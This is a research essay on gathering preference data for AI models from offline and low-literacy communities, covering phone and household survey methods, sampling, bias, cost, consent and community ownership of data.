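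OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec, and its staff then decided which to adopt. It considered only preferences that many participants shared, so a view held strongly by a small group was unlikely to change the Spec. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. This leaves much of the power with the company. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

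In a follow-up with the same prompts, OpenAI asked people to rate six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). People could also add their own criteria, but no other participant saw them. If one person wrote that an answer should mention duties to ancestors, nobody could find out whether thousands of others would agree. A second round that showed people each other's suggestions would fix this with little extra work.

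The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, lets participants respond to one another. Its *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which people discuss AI and look for common ground. The organisation's publications give different totals for 2025. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, while *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds with more than 10,000. Both report about 70 countries.

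The dialogues mostly ask about AI in society, not about which answer is better. For example, 81% of participants saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, but 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. The organisation says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results, but it gives no example of a model that changed because of them. Agnew, its research director, describes a more technical use, checking how well AI models predict the answers of particular groups. That could show where simulated respondents are inaccurate, at least for the kinds of people who take part.

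Newer consultations have been larger or have involved several companies. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) used a version of Claude to interview 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages. People in Central and South Asia were more likely than average to want help with learning, while people in North America more often wanted help managing their lives. People could also have different motives for the same wish. In East Asia, those who hoped AI would make them financially independent often wanted to support their parents, so a developer who looked only at the category might mistake a family duty for individual ambition.

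Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum that Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in November 2025. The companies consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Such forums can show what people think after discussion, but the companies are still responsible for turning the participants' conclusions into training data.

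### The people still missing

All of these projects widened the range of people who gave feedback, but none appears to have included people who are offline. PRISM, Global Dialogues, and Ali and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online research marketplace. Chua and colleagues used an online form, Anthropic interviewed people who already had Claude accounts, and Community Alignment hired through a data-labelling platform. Guo and colleagues employed their annotators directly, but these were university students and graduates, many of whom had lived abroad.

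The Collective Intelligence Project calls the participants in Global Dialogues a representative sample of the globe, but they must be far keener on AI than most people. It reports that 67% of them use AI for emotional support at least once a month, while Microsoft estimates that fewer than a fifth of working-age people worldwide use generative AI at all. This difference also casts doubt on the finding that 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives.

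Matching the sample to the world's regions does not solve this. Prolific says that if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the participants will too. But in regions where it has few participants, it accepts people from any country there on a first-come, first-served basis. All the places for sub-Saharan Africa could go to people in Nairobi and Johannesburg, and the regional total would still be correct.

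A large sample can still leave people out. Anthropic interviewed about 23,000 people in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than three times the population. The sub-Saharan African group alone was larger than PRISM's entire sample, but everyone in it used Claude and had time for an interview about AI.

Language requirements also excluded people. Like PRISM, OpenAI required participants to know English, though they could explain their rankings in their own language after reading the prompts and answers in English. The YouGov survey went furthest in matching national populations, by education and region as well as age and gender, but it offered Indians only Hindi or English. Indians who read only Tamil or Bengali, or who cannot read, could not have taken part.

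## How can feedback be collected without reading or an internet connection?

A person who cannot read can still listen to two answers and say which is better. Researchers have several ways to play recordings to people and collect their replies, but most were developed for surveys. The table lists these methods roughly in order of how many people they reach, from fewest to most.

| Method | What the respondent needs | What researchers have used it for |
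|---|---|---|
| Paid work in a phone app | Smartphone, some internet access and usually the ability to read | Speech collection, and comparing AI answers to test models |
| Voice notes in a messaging app | Smartphone, account and mobile data | Surveys |
| Recorded or live phone calls | Any phone, and a signal | Surveys |
| Offline app that uploads later | A device, which a visitor can bring | Surveys |
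| Enumerator with a tablet | Nothing | Surveys and speech collection |

No developer appears to have published preference data collected with the last four methods. How well they would work for AI feedback must therefore be inferred mostly from surveys, whose questions tend to be much shorter than an assistant's answers.

### Smartphones

Karya, an organisation based in India, pays people in low-income communities to do data tasks on a phone, such as recording speech. By January 2026 it had signed up 134,565 workers, 58% of them women, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025). It had paid them $3.2 million, an average of about $24 each, so few of them can be living on the work.

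Researchers have had Karya's workers compare AI answers in at least two projects. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. The app showed workers a question and two answers. They chose the better answer or declared a tie, then recorded their reason aloud so they did not have to type. Three workers judged each of 21,690 pairs. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers in reverse order, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Each judgement took about five minutes and paid 10 rupees, or about 120 rupees an hour.

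*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot called Samiksha, in which Karya workers compared answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The project told them to follow their personal preference and explain it aloud. Two AI judges rated the same answers. The judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the workers' ratings, so AI feedback would have been a poor substitute for theirs. One of the Indian civil-society organisations that advised the team said that if a woman's family opposes her training, a chatbot should not just tell her that she is free to ignore them. That organisation would probably have preferred answer B to answer A on the question about the job abroad.

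The workers in both projects gave their reasons aloud, but they apparently still had to read the answers. Of the 15 Samiksha workers whose backgrounds the researchers list, 14 had studied at university and none was older than 36.

Both projects tested models and did not train them. Microsoft reports a later version of Samiksha with 100,000 human evaluations. Anthropic is building evaluations with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, and says they will inform how it improves future models. The workers therefore influence the models only indirectly. An evaluation can show a developer that its model gives poor farming advice in Kannada, but someone still has to supply the training data to fix it.

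Other systems let people work by listening and speaking. The computer scientist Aditya Vashistha and colleagues designed BSpeak for low-income blind people in India. Workers listened to short clips and repeated them to a speech recogniser, which produced a transcript. ReCall, a related system, offered the same kind of work over ordinary phone calls. Both systems collected transcripts. Comparing two clips by ear is harder than transcribing one, because the worker has to remember the first clip while listening to the second.

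Voice notes on an app such as WhatsApp could reach smartphone owners who don't do data work. A researcher would send a spoken question and two recorded answers, and the respondent would reply with a voice note. The data would cost little. At 16 kilobits per second, a reasonable rate for compressed speech, a 20-second answer takes up 40 kilobytes, and six pairs of answers about half a megabyte. Access to a smartphone is a bigger obstacle, since the method misses anyone without one and many people who have to borrow one. Researchers would also have little control over whether respondents play the two answers hours apart or ask a relative which one to choose.

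### Calls to any phone

Phone calls reach people who have only a basic phone. In a live call, an interviewer reads out the questions and enters the replies. Interactive voice response (IVR) replaces the interviewer with recordings, and the respondent usually presses a key to answer.

Pariyo, Meghani and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of the Data Collection Method on Mobile Phone Survey Participation*, compared the two in Bangladesh and Tanzania by calling randomly generated phone numbers in 2017. The percentages below exclude people who did not answer the question.

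| Sample | Women | Urban | Primary schooling or less | Numbers dialled per completed interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, IVR | 13% | 60% | 31% | 164 |
| Bangladesh, live calls | 37% | 40% | 53% | 20 |
| Bangladesh, census | 50% | 23% | 73% | – |
| Tanzania, IVR | 27% | 58% | 57% | 115 |
| Tanzania, live calls | 36% | 66% | 62% | 12 |
| Tanzania, census | 51% | 30% | 83% | – |

Many of the dialled numbers were probably not in use, so the last column does not mean that 163 Bangladeshis refused for each one who took part. The skew in who took part is harder to dismiss. Live-call samples matched the census more closely than IVR samples on sex and schooling in both countries, though in Tanzania they had an even higher share of city dwellers. *Promised and Lottery Airtime Incentives to Improve Interactive Voice Response Survey Participation* also reports that men, young people or city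 dwellers were over-represented in IVR samples from Bangladesh and Uganda, and cites similar results from Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

Weighting the women in the Bangladeshi IVR sample up to half of the total would give 1,000 interviews the precision of about 455 unweighted ones. It would work only if women who answer automated calls from unknown numbers think like those who don't.

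*Interactive voice response surveys as a method for increasing the representativeness* (Tlhajoane, Muthema and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Malawi that combined interactive voice response (IVR) calls with phone interviews. The IVR call asked people which language they preferred and where they lived, and interviewers later phoned those who said they lived in a rural area. About 24% of the 24,924 phone numbers produced a complete IVR survey. Of the 7,079 people who chose a language, 2,401 (34%) said they lived in a rural area, compared with 84% of the population.

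The screening still saved interviewers time. They needed 6.3 call attempts for each completed interview with screened numbers and 11.9 with the others, partly because they already knew that the screened numbers worked. But screening calls can't reach people who have no phone. In a survey from 2015 and 2016, 33% of Malawian women owned a mobile phone, compared with 53% of men.

An AI model can also conduct the call. Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, compared six ways of surveying 315 women in rural northern India, 38% of whom had no schooling. The ten questions included some about menstruation and contraception. On average, the women answered 46% of the questions when a local volunteer read a paper questionnaire aloud, 74% in a plain automated phone call, and 89% when an AI caller used local forms of address,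 reminded them that they could skip questions, and said things like "hmm" while listening.

It is surprising that the human reader did worst, because reading aloud is the usual way to survey people who cannot read. The women may have been reluctant to discuss contraception with someone local. However, each volunteer used only one method, with three or four volunteers per method, so the differences could partly come from the volunteers or their districts. Maurya also counted the answers without checking whether they were true. A friendly caller might get more answers partly by making people embarrassed to say that they don't know. (The women did not know that the caller was an AI, which would be hard to justify in a project about AI.)

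### Places without a signal

Where there is no network, someone has to bring the questions on a device. Apps such as Open Data Kit and CommCare store a form on a phone or tablet, save the replies, and upload them when the device next has a connection. Recordings for AI feedback would fit easily, since both answers to each of 600 questions would take up about 48 megabytes at the same 16 kilobits per second. The delay before uploading is more of a problem, because an interviewer could use a faulty recording for a week before anyone at the office noticed, and the replies are lost if the tablet breaks before it uploads them.

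These apps usually need someone present who can read the form. To remove that need, Fendji (2026), in *Towards Model as a Library*, proposes turning existing forms into spoken ones that work entirely offline. In this approach, called "Model as a Library", developers would package small speech models as software components, store them on the device, and reuse them in many forms.

The design works by matching sounds. Suppose a form has a field for the crop a farmer planted. Before the survey, local speakers record each possible reply, such as the word for maize, typically five to ten times. A small neural network converts each recording into a list of numbers, and the app averages these lists to make a template for the word. When a farmer replies, the app converts the new recording in the same way and finds the closest template. If the match is close enough, the app enters that crop in the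 form; otherwise, it rejects the reply.

The app therefore cannot invent a crop that nobody recorded, as a generative model might, but it can still mistake one crop for another. Based on published benchmarks of similar networks, Fendji estimates that the speech models would take up about 46 to 202 kilobytes and respond within 60 milliseconds on an Android phone. Nobody has yet tested how accurately the system would recognise words in the field, and Fendji has not settled how it would handle spoken numbers.

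Fendji proposes the system for surveys on subjects such as farming, but it might be better suited to comparing AI answers, because the respondent needs only a few words, such as "first", "second" and "again". On a touchscreen, two large coloured buttons would record the choice without speech recognition. Fendji's system would be more useful for background questions about the respondent's language or occupation, but it could not interpret a spoken reason for a choice.

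An enumerator with a tablet reaches the most people, including those who have never held a phone. The enumerator can explain the task, notice confusion and repeat an answer. This method still misses people who are away for work, who live in places too dangerous to visit, or whose relatives turn the enumerator away. Spoken methods also exclude deaf people unless the enumerator can sign.

Visiting households is also the most expensive method. *Exploring barriers to IVR surveys and the effectiveness of human follow-up calls* attributes the high cost of household surveys to staff and transport. Since most of the expense is in reaching people, it makes sense to ask each person more questions. At 90 seconds per comparison, a half-hour session could produce 20 judgements, so 300 people could supply 6,000. But 300 people represent a country less well than 1,000 do, especially if they all live in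 a few villages.

### From a written comparison to a spoken one

A spoken comparison needs answers of about 50 words, so reading existing preference data aloud would not work. Answers in *PARIKSHA* could be up to 300 words long, which takes about two minutes to say, and few listeners would remember much of the first answer by the end of the second. In 50 words, a model could keep the difference between answers A and B to the question about the job abroad, but it would have to drop most of the practical advice. A developer would also need to check, with people who can read, whether choices between short answers predict choices between long ones.

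In an IVR version, the caller would hear the user's question and then both answers in the same recorded voice. The caller would press 1 for the first answer, 2 for the second, 3 to hear both again, or 4 if neither is any good. Someone who did not ask for a replay might spend 90 seconds on the comparison:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Hear the question | 10 |
| Hear the first answer | 20 |
| Hear the second answer | 20 |
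| Think and press a key | 20 |
| Record a reason | 20 |

At that pace, a ten-minute call yields six judgements. A developer who wants ten judgements on each of 600 comparisons would need 6,000 judgements, or 1,000 calls. At Bangladeshi response rates, completing that many would require dialling about 164,000 numbers by IVR or 20,000 with live interviewers. The Malawian IVR calls cost about $1.10 per minute, so 10,000 minutes would cost $11,000 at that price, before any payment to the callers. Someone would also have to transcribe about 33 hours of recorded reasons.

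Ninety seconds per judgement may be optimistic. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) asked Americans on Prolific to compare pairs of answers from the PRISM data, either as text or as speech. The spoken comparisons took 136 seconds on average and the written ones 79. Participants also read the earlier conversation and rated the sound quality, so a simpler task should be faster. But at 136 seconds, a ten-minute call yields only four judgements, and the developer needs 1,500 calls.

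The same experiment supports asking about ten people per comparison. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, one person's rating of a spoken answer scored 0.31, while the average of about nine people's ratings scored 0.81. If the developer wanted to know whether rural and urban people disagree about each comparison, it would need about ten people from each group, which would double the number of calls.

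Playing the answers in random order keeps a preference for the last one heard from skewing the totals. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, but an answer gains 10 percentage points when it is played second and loses 10 when it is played first. If A is always played first, it gets 50% and the question looks evenly split. If A is played first for half of the callers, it gets 50% from them and 70% from the others, which averages to the correct 60%. The order still adds noise to each person's choices.

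Repeating a comparison with its two options in reverse order shows how many callers are paying attention. One repeat reveals little about an individual, because someone who presses keys at random will choose the same answer half of the time, but it reveals more about the whole group. If 30% of callers chose at random and the rest never changed their minds, 85% of the repeats would match. Careful callers do sometimes change their minds, so a match rate of 85% means that at most about 30% are choosing at random. Callers who always press 1 are a separate problem, but they are easy to spot because they contradict themselves on every repeat. Using one of the six comparisons in each call for this check would raise the number of calls needed from 1,000 to 1,200.

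### Errors in spoken judgements

Hirmer and colleagues reviewed the problems of collecting speech from people who cannot read, mostly in rural parts of poor countries. Of the ten biases they describe, the first two come from how people are chosen, the next three from the interviewer, and the last five from the respondent. The review is not about AI feedback, so the examples in the middle column are hypothetical.

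| Bias | How it could affect a comparison of AI answers | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of community | The team visits only villages near a good road | Choose representative communities, and apply the results only to similar ones |
| Choice of participants | Men supply most of the judgements | Select people at random across groups |
| Confirmation | The interviewer expects villagers to side with the parents, and records a vague reply that way | Use interviewers with no stake in the result |
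| Misunderstanding | A transcriber from another region misreads a reason | Have local interviewers transcribe their own recordings |
| Interviewer's outlook | A devout interviewer reads the religious answer more warmly | Train interviewers and practise with mock interviews |
| Selective recall | People judge advice about debt by the one bad loan they remember | Compare replies with other information about the area |
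| Social desirability | People choose what their neighbours would approve of | Fit the interviewer and setting to local norms |
| Recency | After a poor harvest, every reason concerns money | Check replies against longer-term local data |
| Acquiescence | People choose the answer they think will bring the village a benefit | Avoid linking the interview to one kind of project |
| Priming | A question about family duty influences the next choice | Use neutral prompts that resemble one another |

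The countermeasures come from earlier research and the team's own fieldwork, and the review does not measure how much each one helps. Some of them conflict. For example, a local interviewer understands the dialect but may also know the respondent's father, which could make the respondent less candid.

Politeness should matter less when people choose between two answers than when they say whether they agree with a statement, because neither answer is obviously the polite choice. It could still matter if people can guess what the interviewer wants. For example, if the interviewer works for a health charity, a respondent may favour the answer that recommends a clinic. Hirmer and colleagues also mention research in Nepal in which people gave male interviewers less detail about subjects such as sex and contraception. A recorded voice removes some of these cues, though respondents may still guess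 who sponsors the call.

Relatives are a more serious problem. Hirmer and colleagues write that in the Buganda and Busoga communities in Uganda, a male head of household who is present may speak for his wife and children, and that in some cultures a senior relative has to attend the interview. A daughter who hears the question about the job abroad in front of her father may choose answer B regardless of what she thinks. Headphones and a keypad would help, because an onlooker who sees her press 2 cannot know which answer she heard second. Explaining her choice aloud would reveal it, so giving a reason should be optional.

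Hearing answers instead of reading them may change which one people prefer. Broukhim and colleagues found that a group of listeners and a group of readers favoured the same answer in only 53 of 100 pairs, when chance alone would give 50. If the groups had the same preferences, and could tell the two answers apart as reliably as they rated single answers, they would agree on nearly 80 pairs. Listeners gave less credit for length than readers did, and their written explanations referred more often to whether an answer helped the user. The groups disagreed on 68% of prompts that made sense only after the earlier conversation, and on 35% of the others, so a phone survey should use questions that stand alone.

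Memory probably plays a part too. Both groups saw or heard the answers one after the other and tended to rate the second more highly. In 23% of the spoken comparisons, people went back to the first answer after hearing the second. All the participants were Americans taking part online in English, so the experiment does not show how well people who cannot read would remember the answers. If a study compares online annotators who read with villagers who listen, an apparent difference in values may come from the format. Researchers could avoid this by having some of the online annotators listen as well.

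Translation can change the meaning of the answers people are asked to compare. Hirmer and colleagues give the example of *omunyoro*, which means "husband" to the Toro people of Uganda but a member of the tribe to their neighbours in Bunyoro. Changes in connotation are harder to notice. If a translator renders "independence" in answer A with a word that suggests selfishness, listeners may reject the answer for that reason alone. To catch these problems before the main survey, a second translator could put both answers back into English without seeing the originals, and a few local people could retell them in their own words.

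Speech recognition adds errors to people's spoken answers. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) tested AI models for a phone system that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme. Five women recorded scripted replies in various conditions, such as background noise, and the models filled in a form from the transcripts. GLM-5.1 got 99.6% of the fields right with perfect transcripts, but only 58.7% with transcripts from one speech recogniser. This was an extreme case, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93% using the same recogniser. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, though, and recognition is likely to be worse in languages with few recordings to train on.

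Callers can enter the choice itself on a keypad, which avoids speech recognition errors. Dalmia and colleagues cite one older study in which callers preferred keypads to poor speech recognition, and another in which a carefully designed speech system led to more completed tasks, including among people with low literacy. Misheard choices weaken the measured preference, as careless ones do. If 80% choose answer A and the system swaps 10% of all choices, A's share in the data will fall to 74%, and its lead in the reward model's scores will drop from 1.39 to 1.05. If the system mishears one dialect more than others, people who speak it will seem less decided than they are, and their preferences will have less influence on the model.

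## How can absent communities be recruited, and on what terms?

An enumerator with a tablet can interview people who have never held a phone, but has to find them first. Offline people don't appear on any platform's list, and few African censuses provide researchers with a list of individual citizens, so survey researchers sample places instead of names.

### Drawing a sample without a list

Afrobarometer is a research network that surveys public opinion in about 40 African countries, usually by interviewing 1,200 adults in each. Its *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2022) describes how a national team chooses where to interview. The team uses the latest census to divide the country by region and into urban and rural parts, and gives each part a share of the interviews in proportion to its population. It then draws 150 small census areas at random, with an area twice as populous being twice as likely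 to be chosen, and plans eight interviews in each. In rural regions, teams may draw districts first and then two areas within each district, which reduces travel.

According to an account in The Continent (2023), the interviewers in each area start from a random point and visit the fifth and tenth households they come to. They alternate between interviewing men and women. If the next interview has to be with a woman, the interviewer enters the names of all the adult women in the household into a tablet, which picks one at random. Her husband cannot take her place, and if she is out, the interviewer makes an appointment and moves to the next household only if the woman misses it.

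If a survey draws 150 areas at random, with each area's chance proportional to its adult population, and interviews eight adults in each, every adult has roughly the same chance of selection. In a country with 12 million adults, an area with 800 adults has a 1% chance of being drawn, and eight interviews reach 1% of them. An area with 400 adults has a 0.5% chance of being drawn, but eight interviews reach 2% of them. In both areas, each adult's chance of being interviewed is 1 in 10,000.

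Household size makes the chance of selection slightly unequal. A woman who lives with three other adult women is a quarter as likely to be selected as one who is the only woman at home, so the raw sample has too few people from large households. That would matter for a question about leaving one's parents to work abroad. Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* describes weights that can correct for this imbalance.

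Interviewing neighbours also reduces precision. The network's usual margin of error, 2.8 points, applies to 1,200 people drawn independently. If neighbours' answers have a correlation of 0.1, eight interviews per area reduce the effective sample size to 1,200 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 706, and the margin grows to 3.7 points.

The network still leaves out non-citizens, people in prisons, hospitals and student dormitories, and residents of places too dangerous to visit. Interviewers also skip anyone who speaks none of the survey's official languages. Refusals are harder to see, because a willing household replaces each unwilling one and the total still comes to 1,200. Interviewers therefore record why each visit failed. If people who refuse think differently from those who agree, more interviews do not reduce the resulting error, just as they do not reduce the error from leaving groups out.

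Afrobarometer's interviewers already ask something close to a preference comparison. They read out two opposing statements, ask which is closer to the respondent's view, and then ask whether the respondent agrees or agrees very strongly. They don't use printed cards because many respondents cannot read. An interviewer could read out answers A and B about the job abroad in much the same way.

The existing survey has little room for such questions, though. allAfrica's *Are We There Yet?* reports that the average Round 9 interview ran 33 minutes over the 45-minute estimate, and interviewers judged 17% of respondents impatient (65% in Mauritius). A developer would do better to pay for separate visits.

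Those visits would be expensive. Afrobarometer trains its interviewers for about five days and sends them out in teams of four with a supervisor. If a team finishes one area a day, 1,200 interviews take 750 working days, not counting the training. Jallov, Noren and Matsinhe (2025), in *End-of-Term Evaluation of Afrobarometer's regional program 2023-2025*, report that survey work takes about 70% of the network's budget. Sweden contributed about $6 million to that budget over three years. They still recommend phone interviews only as a complement to visits. They also report that some people in Mozambique want the head of the national statistics institute to co-sign future Afrobarometer reports. A developer that asked villagers for feedback on a model's political answers could face similar pressure.

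### One hundred people from a map

In 2021 a group of civil society organisations ran the Global Assembly, which brought 100 people from around the world together online for 68 hours to discuss climate change. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers drew 100 points by lot from a NASA map of population density, then looked for a trusted local organisation near each, such as a library, a sports club or a faith group. These hosts found candidates mainly by talking to people in the street and knocking on doors, so nobody needed a phone or a formal address. A second lottery chose one person per point from the pool of 675 candidates, in proportions that matched the world's population.

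Hosts then had to make it possible for that person to take part. Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* told them to provide a device, an internet connection and a companion who could interpret. If a member could not read, the host was to record the written materials in a dialect the member understood.

The figures below come from the official evaluation, by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*.

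| Group | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Never at school, or left before age 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16.0% | 21% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Do not think climate change is a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |

No annotator pool described so far comes close to this on education. Of the InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, 89% had a degree. But the second lottery selected members to fit these targets, so the close match does not show that they were typical in other ways. With only 100 places, luck also had a large effect on which countries were represented. Belgium and Singapore each had a member, while Japan, Mexico and Vietnam had none.

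Curato and colleagues found that many hosts had recruited people they knew, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member. Some members knew their hosts from language classes or work in civil society groups, and others called them friends. Covid-19 lockdowns had ruled out door-knocking in many places, and a Latin American host thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. In some small communities, everyone knows everyone. Still, an illiterate farmer who knows the staff of a local charity may hold different views from one who doesn't, and the table cannot show that difference.

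The discussions also covered a narrower range of views than the members held. About a third of the members had said climate change was not a global crisis, but the evaluators noted that climate denial did not feature in the deliberations. They suspect the choice of experts narrowed the debate. Members also often described the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers, and people seldom contradict a teacher. A developer that gave villagers a course on AI before asking for their judgements could measure how well they had learned the material rather than their own views.

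Language made this worse, because English was the common language and 64% of members needed an interpreter. Some interpreters reduced a long story to one sentence, and one member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed an interpreter giving opinions that the Hindi speaker had not expressed. Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others. One South American woman rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host's connection, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

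The global citizens' assembly for the UN climate talks had nearly $1 million in funding, or about $10,000 for each of its 100 members, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens' assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks* (2021). An assembly of this kind is a poor way to estimate what share of people prefer a given answer, since a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points. It is better suited to finding out what reasons people give and which considerations the candidate answers leave out.

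A successor assembly met between January and March 2026 to discuss food and climate. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes nearly the same recruitment method, with 105 members, 5 to 10 candidates per place and slightly more places for countries vulnerable to climate change. This shows that organisers can repeat this kind of recruitment, though again for policy discussion rather than AI feedback.

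### What AI developers have tried

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that most teams had serious trouble recruiting people across the digital divide, largely because the available platforms did not reach them. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. An online panel's approval of an assistant's answers may therefore partly reflect its members' optimism about AI.

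A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held group discussions both online and in person, but speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper performed poorly on Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, which have millions of speakers. A team that relies on automatic transcripts may therefore lose much of what usually absent people say, even when it meets them in person.

OpenAI set up a team to collect public input and build it into its models, but its 2025 survey still required English. Other projects also limit who can take part. The Collective Intelligence Project recruits through Prolific, and Karya's workers need smartphones. Household sampling is an old and well-documented method, but no developer appears to have used it to collect preference data.

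### Payment, ownership and control

Paying each person is the simplest arrangement. One of OpenAI's grant teams, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform that pays African creative workers for teaching AI systems about their designs and backgrounds. Payment compensates people for their time, but they usually have no say after that. Someone who sells 20 judgements for a day's wage has no control over which model they shape or who profits from it.

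A fair rate is also hard to set. Every Global Assembly member received $600, according to Curato and colleagues. Where people earn less than $10 a day, that is at least two months' income, which could make the offer hard to refuse. Yet some members had to spend the money on equipment or a safe place to connect. It would be fairer to cover such costs separately. Members paid through a local host may also not receive the full amount, as the evaluators documented in isolated cases.

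Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that belongs to five iwi (tribes), chose a different arrangement when it built speech recognition for Māori. It first explained the project to elders and recorded their voices, then opened it to everyone. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days, and that they supplied over 300 hours of speech. The resulting system recognises Māori with 92% accuracy, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). A community that trusts the collector can therefore help remove the barrier that the Rappler team met.

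People contributed recordings on the understanding that Te Hiku would use them only for the benefit of Māori. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, contributors keep ownership of their data, and Te Hiku's *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* recounts that technology companies tried to buy the data and Te Hiku refused.

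Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, shares authorship as well as data. In a machine translation project it described in 2020, speakers without formal training helped collect texts, build systems and judge the results for more than 30 languages. Because they were colleagues in the research, they could question the task itself, which a villager who only presses 1 or 2 cannot do. But this approach suits people who have time, an internet connection and an interest in the technology, and most people in absent communities lack at least one of these.

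Indigenous organisations have also written general principles. The best known are the CARE principles of 2019 (unrelated to the dataset by Guo and colleagues), which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. First Nations in Canada use an older set called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Under both, a community has rights over data about it, in addition to the rights of each member. In The Spinoff's article, a Māori speaker named Shedlock argues that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective, because many people hold it at once.

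These principles are hard to apply to preference data. A community can take back a recording, but once a developer has trained a model on thousands of people's choices, the only reliable way to remove one village's influence is to retrain the model without that village's data. A licence that allows only uses that benefit the community also seems to rule out a general assistant, which serves everyone. If every under-represented community insisted on such terms, general models would stay as skewed as they are now.

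As a compromise, a community could license its data for a named model and a fixed period, and decide again before each later use. Or it could keep its questions and judgements and use them to test models that developers submit. The second option protects the data better but gives the community only indirect influence over training.

Collective control also risks letting leaders speak for members who disagree with them. Elders who approve a project may not share the views of the young women in their village, and a council that owns the data could withhold judgements it dislikes. Projects should therefore require each person's consent as well as the leaders' permission. People should be able to refuse even after the leaders have agreed, and to answer without the leaders seeing their answers.

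### Consent from someone who has never used a chatbot

Afrobarometer's interviewers read out a fixed introduction, promise confidentiality and ask for consent aloud. That works for an opinion poll because most people understand what it means to be asked their opinion. Preference data need a longer explanation. Participants have to know that a machine wrote both of the answers they are comparing and that either may be wrong. They also need to know that their choices will help change how the machine answers other people, that a company may make money from this, and that nobody can undo the change after a certain date. If the interviewer records them explaining a choice, they should know that others might recognise their voice.

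A signature or a "yes" is weak evidence that someone has understood all this, so it would be better to ask people to explain in their own words what will happen to their choices. Someone who replies that the government will use them to decide where to build a clinic has not consented to training an AI model, however willing they are. The interviewer can explain again, or thank them, pay them and leave.

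A demonstration would also help. The enumerator could let the person ask an assistant their own question, through an interpreter if necessary. The enumerator could then play an answer that is fluent but false, because a demonstration without one would be close to an advertisement.

### Can a newcomer judge the answers?

Even with proper consent, there is a serious objection to asking for feedback from people who have never used a chatbot. They do not know what it is for or how it tends to fail. They may mistake it for an official, trust whichever answer sounds more confident, or choose at random out of politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations express no real preference, and this seems especially likely here.

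The objection is right about some tasks. A newcomer would struggle to notice an invented legal citation, or to judge how long an answer should be on a screen they have never used. But the question about the job abroad requires judgement about families, and a grandmother who has watched three children emigrate may know more about that than a graduate on Upwork. The InstructGPT annotators worked before ChatGPT existed, so few of them can have had much experience with such assistants either, and OpenAI trained them for the task. Other people's opinions can be unstable too. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public views changed frequently, sometimes from one day to the next.

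Researchers could measure how much experience matters. They could give a randomly chosen half of a village sample a demonstration and an hour's practice, and repeat some comparisons in both halves. If practice makes people more consistent without changing the group's overall preferences, newcomers' judgements are noisy but usable. If it changes those preferences, the researchers have to decide which preferences to train on, and should look closely at what participants learned from the practice.

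Deliberation, in which people hear evidence and discuss it before they decide, is a more ambitious remedy, and it can change opinions a great deal. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming moved by 29 percentage points in the 2026 assembly. The article, by one of the organisers, attributes this to members having time and evidence, but they may also have been following the experts, as the evaluators suspected in 2021. Either way, people who have deliberated no longer represent neighbours who haven't, so a developer should record their choices before and after deliberation.

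A third approach asks people about situations and doesn't need a chatbot. Two of OpenAI's grant teams did something similar. One built a chatbot that presented scenarios and drafted "value cards" for participants to review, and the other had experts work out which considerations mattered in particular cases. An enumerator could do this without a screen by asking: "A young man has been offered work abroad, and his parents want him to stay. He asks an adviser who does not know the family. What should the adviser ask him first?" A villager might reply that it depends on whether he has brothers at home. Comparing answers A and B would not have brought this up, because neither mentions brothers.

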